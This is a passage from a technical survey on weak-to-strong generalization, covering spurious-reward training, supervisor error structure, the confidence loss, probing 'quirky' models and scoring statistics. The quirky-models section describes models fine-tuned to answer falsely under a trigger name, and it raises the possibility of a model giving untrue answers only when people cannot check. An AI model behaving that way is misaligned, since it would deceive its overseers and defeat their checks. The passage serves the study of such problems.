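The model could still move pieces legally in Horde, but most of its strategy did not carry over. However, its only input was the position on the board, so nobody could tell it that Black's goal had changed. Its failure therefore shows what learned habits produce under a new rule, but not whether a model can follow a new rule once someone states it, which is at least possible to do with a language model.

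### Training on false labels

A student can pass all these checks and still improve for reasons unrelated to its supervisor's labels. Shao and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. Each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, normally depending on whether it is correct.
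3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.
4. A limit called clipping keeps any one update from changing the probability of a word fragment too much.

Shao and colleagues kept everything else the same and varied what earned a reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Change in points | Final score |
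|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | 63.2% |

Rewards assigned by coin flip contained no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Without the coin-flip test, someone who saw the gain from rewarding wrong answers could have concluded that a model can learn mathematics from bad labels. Llama and OLMo models trained with false rewards mostly did not improve or got worse.

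Some of the improvement came from the way the model wrote its answers. Before training, it used Python code in 65% of them and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with each of the false rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

The starting score was also low for this model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its chat template and 72.2% without it. So the coin-flip training brought the model to about the level it could reach with a better prompt. The model scored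 about six points above that level when trained with rewards for correct answers, and about four points above it when trained with rewards for the untrained model's most common answers.

Results on newer problems also point to recall. On the 2024 AIME, rewarding answers by coin flip and rewarding wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which came after the training data of all the models tested, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The exam has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

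### The same control on fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with generated problems. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept 300 of each for validation.

Since the answers are often long decimals that models rarely get exactly right, the group gave partial credit. If the model answers a and the true value is b, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

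r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the true value is 8,586, an answer of 8,500 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error and about 0.005 for relative error, so the reward is about 0.495.

With this correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for a common wrong answer gave at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared on the ten-step ones. When the group gave better answers lower rewards, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues present these results as curves, without final scores. On MATH-500, by contrast, the random and wrong-answer rewards had clearly raised the same model's accuracy.

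The group concludes that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The contrast with RandomCalculation supports this, but the two benchmarks differ in more than age. RandomCalculation consists of bare arithmetic with awkward decimals, and its score measures how close answers are to the correct values instead of the share that are correct. A better test would use new problems in the style of MATH-500, at a difficulty the model can already handle.

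### Why random rewards can help

Researchers still disagree about why training on coin-flip rewards produces a gain. Since GRPO subtracts the group average, a coin-flip reward is as likely to push a correct answer down as up. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a word fragment with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it. For one with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, so clipping never stops its rise. Fragments that the model already favours can therefore keep becoming more likely. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism and add that on a leaked benchmark the favoured fragments are often the memorized answers. The same mechanism would also favour correct answers that a model is confident of but has not memorized.

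Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of word fragments, and switching it off often improved the results. With random rewards, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before its training broke down. The smallest Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains. The researchers argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage.

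Chen and colleagues' formula explains why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not the improvement. If n of G answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total push of n(G − n)/G. By their calculation, random rewards from coin flips reduce that push by the same amount on average, so the average push is zero for strong and weak models alike. They also tested mostly on MATH-500, and they acknowledge that the original Llama and the model that taught it both show signs of having trained on that benchmark.

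Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received random rewards for answering "questions" made of random tokens. When these came with a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. The paper reports the same pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model. Because the training contained no real problems, it must have brought out something the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the cause as an open question but finds agreement that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

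### Using the control in a weak-to-strong experiment

Experimenters can use the control without settling the cause. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding training runs with false rewards as a routine diagnostic. For a student that imitates a supervisor's labels, the simplest version of the control is to shuffle the labels, so that each problem gets the supervisor's answer to a different problem. The student then sees the same format and mix of answers, but gets no information about which answer belongs to which problem. In chess, a shuffled move would usually be illegal, so a random legal move is better.

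Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the untrained student 35%, the student trained on weak labels 55%, and the ceiling 70%. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. If a copy trained on shuffled labels reaches 50%, then 15 of the student's 20 points of improvement didn't depend on which label went with which problem, and the PGR alone doesn't show this.

This control would have been useful in the chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, where every untrained model scored 0.0%. Students trained on random legal moves would have learned to write a move in the required form, and their scores would have shown how much of the improvement came from that alone.

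In imitation, unlike in reinforcement learning, a control student that trains long enough on shuffled labels learns to give random answers. Its gain from learning the format may come early and then disappear, so a low final score proves little. The experimenter should record the control's score throughout training and compare its best score with that of the student trained on real weak labels.

Without such a control, tolerance of bad labels is easy to misread. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in reinforcement learning with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels on mathematics and science problems. At 50%, its performance degraded on graph problems, and Llama's degraded more generally. The Qwen result on mathematics may not be evidence of learning from weak labels, because Shao and colleagues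 had obtained large gains for a Qwen model with rewards assigned by coin flips.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on clean data clearly outperformed models trained on data with validated label errors, across three benchmarks and five variants of the training algorithm. On the AIME, the models trained on faulty labels began to collapse after 400 steps, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

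If the student clearly beats the control, the content of the labels mattered. That content may have taught the student something new or only helped it select a method it already had.

### When a memorized method counts as skill

A student can pass every check by applying a general method it learned in pretraining to a new problem. Changing a rule detects only methods that depend on the old rule. For example, a student that has learned to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles by trying every possible assignment can do so just as well when knights are the liars.

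Srivastava and colleagues do not consider this a defect. They claim protection only against recall of exact instances, and they count the use of a learned general strategy as genuine algorithmic learning. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure what a model can do, because people also solve new problems with methods they learned from books. It is also reasonable in a weak-to-strong experiment that tests whether a student can use its existing knowledge to overcome its supervisor's mistakes, since future AI systems will presumably have a great deal of such knowledge too.

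If an experiment is meant to show that weak labels can bring out a latent skill, meaning one learned without examples of skilled performance, the student must not have memorized the method. A student that learned the method from textbooks and needed only a hint to use it provides no evidence about latent skills, even if every test problem was new.

Making the problems too large for the known method rarely solves this. A model would have to try more than 50 million smaller primes to factor the product of two ten-digit primes by trial division, so a correct answer could not have come from that method. But the ceiling model would almost certainly fail too, leaving no gap to recover.

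Training a model from scratch lets the experimenter control which methods it is exposed to, but only if the training data leave out skilled performance. The chess transformer was trained on hundreds of millions of moves chosen by Stockfish, even though its training data included no board with three white queens.

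## Choosing the weak supervisor and the errors in its labels

Accuracy measures how many of a supervisor's labels are wrong, but not which ones. The same student can score very differently when trained on labels from two supervisors that each solve 80% of the problems, because students learn some kinds of mistake easily and others hardly at all. With generated problems, the experimenter can choose which mistakes the labels contain, as well as which supervisor to use.

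### Five kinds of supervisor

| Supervisor | What it models about human oversight | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on correct answers | An overseer who has learned the task but can't do the harder cases | People overseeing a superhuman system would have few correct answers to learn from |
| Small model used as it is | An overseer with only general knowledge | Many of its errors come from misunderstanding the format |
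| Limited program, such as a shallow chess search or a solver stopped early | An overseer with a sound method and too little time | Its errors are more regular than a person's |
| Person with little training | Human error itself | A novice's mistakes may differ from an expert's |
| Correct answers to easy problems only | An overseer who labels only what they can check | Overseers don't always know where their competence ends |

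Most researchers use a small trained model as the weak supervisor, which takes little compute and works for almost any task. Burns and colleagues warn that its mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, because it will have read so much human writing. The students in the OpenAI experiment had no similar practice at predicting a smaller model, so they may have surpassed their supervisors more easily than a future model would surpass its human ones. A supervisor from the student's own model family can have the opposite drawback, because the student can't correct a misconception that both models picked up in pretraining.

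Using an untrained small model as the weak supervisor requires no correct answers, which is realistic, but the model may be unable to do the task at all. The untrained models in the chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues scored 0.0%.

An experimenter who uses a program as the weak supervisor can set its weakness exactly. A chess search that looks two moves ahead can't detect a checkmate in three, though it may pick the mate's first move by luck. In the puzzle about Ada, Ben and Cleo, a solver that stops after the first two statements has two assignments left and must guess between them.

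Burns and colleagues suggest using third-grade schoolchildren as supervisors, but they did not try it. They also compare their design to "sandwiching", a proposal in which non-experts supervise a model and experts judge the result. With generated problems, a program can replace the experts, but paying the non-experts would still be expensive. At a minute per puzzle, one person would need about 830 hours to label the 50,000 chess puzzles that each OpenAI student trained on. The non-experts would also have to work without a calculator, a chess engine or a chatbot.

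### Two supervisors who are right 80% of the time

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 additions of two-digit numbers, of which 2,000 need a carry. One supervisor gives a random wrong answer to 20% of the sums, whether or not they need a carry. Another adds each column correctly but drops every carry, so for 47 + 38 it writes 75 instead of 85. It gets all 2,000 carry sums wrong and the other 8,000 right, so it is also 80% accurate.

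A student could learn to add correctly or to drop the carry. The table shows how often each rule would match the labels.

| Student's rule | Matches labels with random errors | Matches labels with dropped carries | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add correctly | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Drop every carry | About 64% | 100% | 80% |

If the supervisor makes random errors, correct addition is still the rule that best fits its labels. A student that looks for a general rule will therefore learn to add correctly, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) will be 1 if the ceiling model scores 100%. If the supervisor instead always drops carries, addition without carrying fits the labels perfectly, and a student that learns this rule has a PGR of 0. Ordinary training rewards matching the labels, so more data from this supervisor would only reinforce the wrong rule.

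A real student would probably end up somewhere in between. If it trains on the dropped-carry labels and scores 90%, with no mistakes on the easier sums, it must get half of the carry sums right. Because the experimenter designed the error, they can compute the supervisor's wrong answer to any test problem and compare it with the student's. A student that answers 75 to 47 + 38 has copied its supervisor, while one that answers 83 has made a mistake of its own. If the supervisor is a small model, the experimenter can still compare wrong answers but usually can't tell what rule produced them.

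Almost any current language model can add two-digit numbers, so the example tests whether bad labels make a student stop using a skill it already has, not whether they help it learn a new one.

### Which errors students copied

Burns and colleagues tested how much the structure of a supervisor's errors matters. They first set up a case where the student could easily copy the supervisor. They ran questions from the SciQ science dataset through a mid-sized model and saved its activations. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 activation values. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all the values, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the ones that supervisor didn't use.

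The students barely improved on their supervisors. Their answers matched the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct, so they had learned many of the errors.

The group then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to keep the accuracy the same. The students scored well above the accuracy of these labels. In a third version, the group took the labels from the supervisor with 300 values and flipped some of them at random. The student reached about that supervisor's original accuracy, averaging out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

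Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned full language models on labels with different error patterns. Each set of labels was as accurate as the real weak supervisor's, but the group chose the wrong labels in one of five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

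The PGR varied greatly among these sets, as did the course of training. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the group added a sentence to the prompt stating whether the supervisor had labeled the answer correct. The student could then match every label by copying it from the prompt. The mean PGR was 0.002 with plain training, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, an added training term that had worked well on the language datasets, the mean was 0.046 instead of about 0.8. That average is uncertain, with a reported margin of ±0.108, but the loss did help noticeably on several tasks.

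These results make random errors a poor substitute for human errors, but they are still useful as a control. An experimenter can train one student on the real supervisor's labels and a second on correct answers with random errors added at the same rate. The difference between the two students' scores measures how much the structure of the supervisor's errors matters. Adding random noise to the real supervisor's labels does not provide this control. When Burns and colleagues added such noise, students reproduced the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

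### The confidence loss

In ordinary training, a loss function measures how far the student's prediction is from the label, and each update reduces that distance. The confidence loss adds a second target, the student's own current answer. For yes-or-no questions, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's probability of "yes", and c the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The loss is

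L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, c)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of distance between a predicted probability f and a target q:

CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. Starting at zero presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is before training reinforces its own answers.

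The formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, (1 − α)w + αc. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.3, or "no". With α at 0.75, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which still favours the student's answer of "yes".

In each batch, the group set the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes", instead of fixing it at 0.5, because half of the correct answers in the datasets were "yes". This keeps the student from growing confident that every answer is the same, but it works only when there are few possible answers, which rules out chess moves and prime factors. To use the confidence loss on arithmetic, an experimenter can ask whether a stated result is correct and make half of the stated results correct.

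On the language datasets, the loss worked mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. The smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training.

The loss reinforces the student's existing predictions. In the addition example, it would help a student that still adds correctly avoid copying the dropped carries, but it would make a student that had already adopted the supervisor's rule more confident in that rule.

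### Bias from the supervisor's training data

A supervisor may make systematic mistakes because it has seen too few problems of one type. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse this case mathematically, using a simplified regression model with a majority and a minority group of examples. If the minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data it labels for the student, the student outperforms the supervisor once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor no matter how many labels it gets.

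In the simplest case, where the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the errors caused by this bias are proportional to

- supervisor: (t − a)²
- student: (b − a)²

Here a is the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, b is its share of the data the supervisor labels, and t is its share of the test data. If a is 40%, b is 10% and t is 50%, the supervisor's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student has less error from other sources, so it does worse than the supervisor only if the two groups differ enough.

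Surprisingly, balancing the student's data can therefore do harm. If the minority made up 10% of the supervisor's training data, then in this simple case it should also make up 10% of the problems that the supervisor labels. A generator can easily produce the same proportion of carry sums for both datasets. When the shares are unequal, Liu, Dong and Lei also propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. They report consistent improvements on image benchmarks with ten pairs of models.

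### Quirky models

A student that has learned to give its supervisor's wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested for such latent knowledge, which a model represents but doesn't report, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Five of their twelve datasets consist of generated arithmetic problems.

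1. Generate equations, some right and some wrong, and add the name Alice or Bob to each.
2. Fine-tune a model to judge the equations correctly for Alice and by a false rule for Bob. Bob accepts a result only if it is the true one with its first digit raised by one. For 47 + 38, he accepts 95 and rejects 85.
3. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict the correct judgement. Use only Alice's easy questions, the quarter of the dataset with the smallest numbers.
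4. Apply the probe to Bob's hard questions, the quarter with the largest numbers.

The group did this with eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on every dataset separately. It scored a probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. Averaged over the datasets, probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, little better than guessing. Probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, and this score served as the ceiling. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between 0.53 and the ceiling. It recovered 89% when the probe trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and the test included Bob's easier ones.

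| PGR of the best method | Trained on all of Alice's questions, tested on all of Bob's | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Subtraction | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Multiplication | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Squaring | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Subtraction lost almost half of its PGR in the harder test, while multiplication lost hardly any, so a result for one kind of arithmetic is a poor guide to the others. PGR can also be unreliable when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. Outside arithmetic, a dataset about book authors had a floor and ceiling of 0.64, and its PGRs in the harder test ranged from 5.38 to −23.80.

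Because Alice's answers are always correct, a probe trained on them could learn to detect either whether an equation is right or whether the model is about to answer "True". In the models' middle layers, probes mostly learned to detect whether the equation was right. In later layers, they sometimes learned to predict the model's answer instead, and so repeated Bob's mistakes.

The arithmetic results are less surprising than they may seem, because the model probably needs the correct answer to produce Bob's wrong one. The obvious way to apply his rule is to compute the true result and change its first digit. The test would be harder if Bob's rule were to drop carries, because the model could then apply it without computing the true sum. The quirky models were also trained on correct answers for Alice, which a weak-to-strong student is never given.

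Burns and colleagues have some evidence that training a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels makes the right answers easier to read from the strong model's activations. On a subset of their language datasets, a probe trained on correct answers reached 72% accuracy on the original strong model's activations. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct answers. The probe itself needed correct labels, though, so this doesn't solve the problem for an overseer who lacks them.

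Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was using Bob's rule, without training the detector on any of Bob's questions. The detector learned what probe readings normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. The best versions ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's hard questions 95% of the time. The method depends on the model having an honest mode to compare against. They acknowledge that a model might instead use the same mechanism for every question, and that this mechanism might give untrue answers only when people can't check them.

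Later work has mostly moved away from arithmetic. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and could uncover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that probes can recover correct answers, but instead of using an outside probe, it trains a second personality inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) lists the quirky models among its benchmarks but describes them as a set of 1,200 factual questions, so its results may not cover any of the generated arithmetic.

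### Correct labels for easy problems only

An overseer who knows that carries are a weak point could decline to label the 2,000 sums that need one. The remaining 8,000 labels would all be correct, but they would fit both rules equally well, since dropping the carry makes no difference when there isn't one. What the student does with harder sums then depends on what it learned in pretraining and on which rule training favours. Leaving the 2,000 sums unlabelled is still better than giving them labels that support the wrong rule.

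Before large language models became the usual subjects, researchers studied generalization from easier to harder problems in small networks trained from scratch, so the test problems could not have leaked in through pretraining. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used prefix sums, where the network reads a string of bits and outputs 1 at each position where the number of ones so far is odd, and 0 elsewhere. For 1, 0, 0, 1 the answer is 1, 1, 1, 0. The networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on strings of 40 and 44 bits.

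The group compared ordinary networks, which have a fixed number of layers, with recurrent ones, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. At a depth of 48 layers, recurrent networks solved 35.2% of the 40-bit strings and ordinary ones 22.8%. The recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings when they repeated the block more often than in training. On mazes, networks trained on 9-by-9 grids with 20 repetitions solved about half of the 13-by-13 grids, and five extra repetitions raised this to more than 70%. The networks learned a general procedure from short problems but needed more computation to carry it out on long ones. Experimenters who test language models should likewise let them write longer answers to harder problems.

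Results with pretrained language models are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues' chess models improved on puzzles moderately harder than those they had trained on, but not on the hardest. On the language datasets, the group called a question easy if even small models reliably answered it. Large models trained only on correctly labeled easy questions often did well, but adding harder questions to the training data generally raised accuracy.

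Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made a finer comparison on six public benchmarks. They estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability θ equals the question's difficulty β. The group sorted each benchmark into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models scored below their zero-shot baseline.

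These results conflict with a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues suspect that different definitions of difficulty explain part of the disagreement. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for the models on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another.

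A failure caused by a change of format can look like a failure on harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) used planning problems in which some steps can run in parallel and the task is to find the shortest total time. A program can compute the answer by finding the longest chain of dependent steps. The paper presented each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as code. Models trained only on graphs or code did very well on new problems in the same format, but often failed to apply the procedure to problems in ordinary language, even though the structure was identical.

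The order of training mattered as well. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 69.8% of the ordinary-language problems after 80 steps of reinforcement learning on problems in that format. It solved 78.2% after 40 steps on graphs followed by 40 on ordinary language, but only 43.1% when the order was reversed. An overseer who can check only the graph version of a problem may therefore provide useful supervision, but the student also needs some training in the format where people will use it. An experiment meant to measure the effect of difficulty alone needs easy and hard problems in the same format.

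## Running and scoring an experiment: a worked example

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a student can get better at eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles by training on the labels of a supervisor that solves only 40% of them. The scores here are invented, but the same calculations apply to real experiments. These puzzles suit the experiment because, as *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) points out, they require only basic Boolean logic and no specialist knowledge.

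### The puzzles and the four seeds

Each of the eight people makes one statement, and all eight statements have the same form. Ada might say, "If Ben is a knight, then Cleo is a knave; otherwise, Dan is a knight." A statement like this is true in exactly half of the possible assignments, so it doesn't by itself reveal whether the speaker is a knight. Joining three claims with "or" would be a mistake, because the statement would be true in seven cases out of eight and a student could do well by guessing that anyone who says "or" is a knight.

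To compute the answer, the program can treat the whole puzzle as one logical formula, as *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) does:

(P<sub>1</sub> ⇔ Q<sub>1</sub>) and (P<sub>2</sub> ⇔ Q<sub>2</sub>) and … and (P<sub>8</sub> ⇔ Q<sub>8</sub>)

P<sub>1</sub> means the first person is a knight, Q<sub>1</sub> is what that person claims, and ⇔ means the two statements are both true or both false. With eight people there are 256 possible assignments, and exactly one has to satisfy the formula.

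Each speaker has 840 possible statements, which gives about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> puzzles if those that differ only by swapped names count as one. Even if only one in ten has a unique solution, and 10<sup>12</sup> of those have leaked, a new puzzle has about one chance in 600,000 of matching a leaked one.

The experimenter draws four sets of puzzles, each from its own private seed.

| Set | Puzzles | Who supplies the answers | Purpose |
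|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training | 10,000 | The program | Fine-tuning the supervisor |
| Weak labelling | 10,000 | The supervisor for the student, the program for the ceiling model | Fine-tuning the student and the ceiling model |
| Validation | 1,000 | The same as for weak labelling | Deciding when to stop training |
| Test | 2,000 | The program | Scoring all the models |

EleutherAI divides its data into the same four sets. The program also removes duplicates across the sets. To check later whether the student has memorized its training puzzles, the experimenter can change all or part of one statement in each puzzle, as in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), and recompute the answers.

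### Training and testing

A model must classify all eight people correctly to solve a puzzle, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of success. The experiment has five steps.

1. Fine-tune the supervisor on the first set. It solves 40% of the test puzzles.
2. Have the supervisor label the second and third sets.
3. Test the student before any training, with a prompt that explains exactly how to write the answer. It solves 50%.
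4. Fine-tune the student on the supervisor's labels. It now solves 55%.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on the same puzzles with correct answers. This is the ceiling model, and it solves 85%.

Any extra training the student gets should also go to the ceiling model. In their work on chat preferences, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on the conversations without the preference labels. This also improved models trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same extra round. The PGR still rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If they had kept the old ceiling, they would have counted some of the general benefit of the extra training as weak-to-strong generalization.

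The experimenter should also choose the scoring rule before seeing any results, because the rule affects the PGR. Suppose the score counts people instead of whole puzzles, and the supervisor is right about 85% of the people, the trained student 91% and the ceiling model 97%. The PGR would be 6/12, or 0.5, while the same answers give 0.33 when only complete solutions count.

### PGR and Recovery

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the student with its supervisor:

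PGR = (55 − 40) / (85 − 40) = 15/45 = 0.33

Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose trust functions select the supervisor's most reliable labels, use a measure called Recovery. It starts from the student's score before training:

Recovery = (55 − 50) / (85 − 50) = 5/35 = 0.14

The untrained student already beat the supervisor by 10 points, which would have given it a PGR of 0.22. Training on weak labels added only 5 of the 35 points that correct labels could add, so the PGR of about a third overstates how much of the missing ability training brought out. The PGR is the relevant figure for an overseer who wants to know whether the student's answers are better than their own. Recovery is more useful for deciding whether labelling 10,000 puzzles was worth the effort.

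As long as the student stays below the ceiling, the measure with the lower starting score gives the higher result. The two measures can differ greatly in real experiments. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on a random sample of weak labels. They report Recovery, and PGR can be calculated from their scores.

| Test | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
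|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 28.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average of five multiple-choice datasets | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA, one of the five | 33.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 0.45 | −0.77 |

Training on weak labels lowered the student's score on OpenBookQA by 11 points, yet its PGR there is a respectable 0.45. On the five datasets combined, PGR is very high, but nearly all of it comes from ability the student had before training.

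In chess, Recovery is the misleading figure because it includes everything the model gained by learning to write a valid move. The multiple-choice questions didn't have this problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, so even an untrained model always gave a valid answer.

The same thing could happen with the puzzles. Suppose the untrained student solves half of them but usually writes its answer as a paragraph, and the scoring program accepts only a list. Its measured score might be 5% instead of 50%. Recovery would then be (55 − 5) / (85 − 5), or 0.63, even though training taught the student no more about logic. PGR would stay at 0.33, since its formula doesn't include the untrained score. It helps to use a scoring program that accepts more formats and to report how many answers it couldn't read. Publishing all four scores is safest,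 because readers can then compute both measures.

### How uncertain the result is

If a model solves a share p of n test puzzles, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the trained student, with p = 0.55 and n = 2,000, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way. Halving it would require four times as many puzzles, which are trivial to generate but take computing time to answer.

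PGR depends on three scores, and their errors are related because all three scores come from the same 2,000 puzzles. If those puzzles happen to be easy, all three scores rise. The experimenter therefore needs to record which models solved each puzzle. Here is one set of results that fits the invented scores.

| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Number of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 600 |
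| Right | Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 440 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 500 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 220 |

The standard way to get an interval from such data is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets:

1. Draw 2,000 puzzles at random from the 2,000, putting each one back after drawing it. Some puzzles will appear several times and others not at all.
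2. For every puzzle drawn, keep the results of all three models together.
3. Compute the three scores and the PGR.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

For the counts in the table, the interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.38. Resampling each model's results separately would wrongly widen it to about 0.27 to 0.39.

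The student's 5-point gain from training needs a similar comparison. Suppose it now solves 250 puzzles that it missed before and misses 150 that it used to solve. If training had made no difference, each of these 400 puzzles would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. The gain is therefore very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of puzzles. The 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 7 points, which puts Recovery between roughly 0.09 and 0.20.

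Uzunoğlu and colleagues use this paired test to compare students trained on filtered weak labels with students trained on correct answers. However, they look at which student scored higher and then test only for a difference in that direction, which halves the p-value. Doubling the p-values to correct for this would leave seven of their 12 significant differences below the usual threshold of 0.05. They also call a result "near-lossless" when the test finds no significant difference. This is easier to achieve with a small test set, because the test can then miss real differences. An interval for the difference would show how large a loss the data can rule out.

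These intervals don't account for randomness in training. A student that sees the same data in a different order may score a few points higher or lower, so the experimenter should train several copies and report every score. The intervals also don't show whether the result would hold for other problem families. EleutherAI tested a version of the confidence loss on 21 datasets and found that it beat ordinary training on 16. But two statistical tests across the datasets gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, and the group considers the evidence weak.

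### When the ceiling is close to the supervisor

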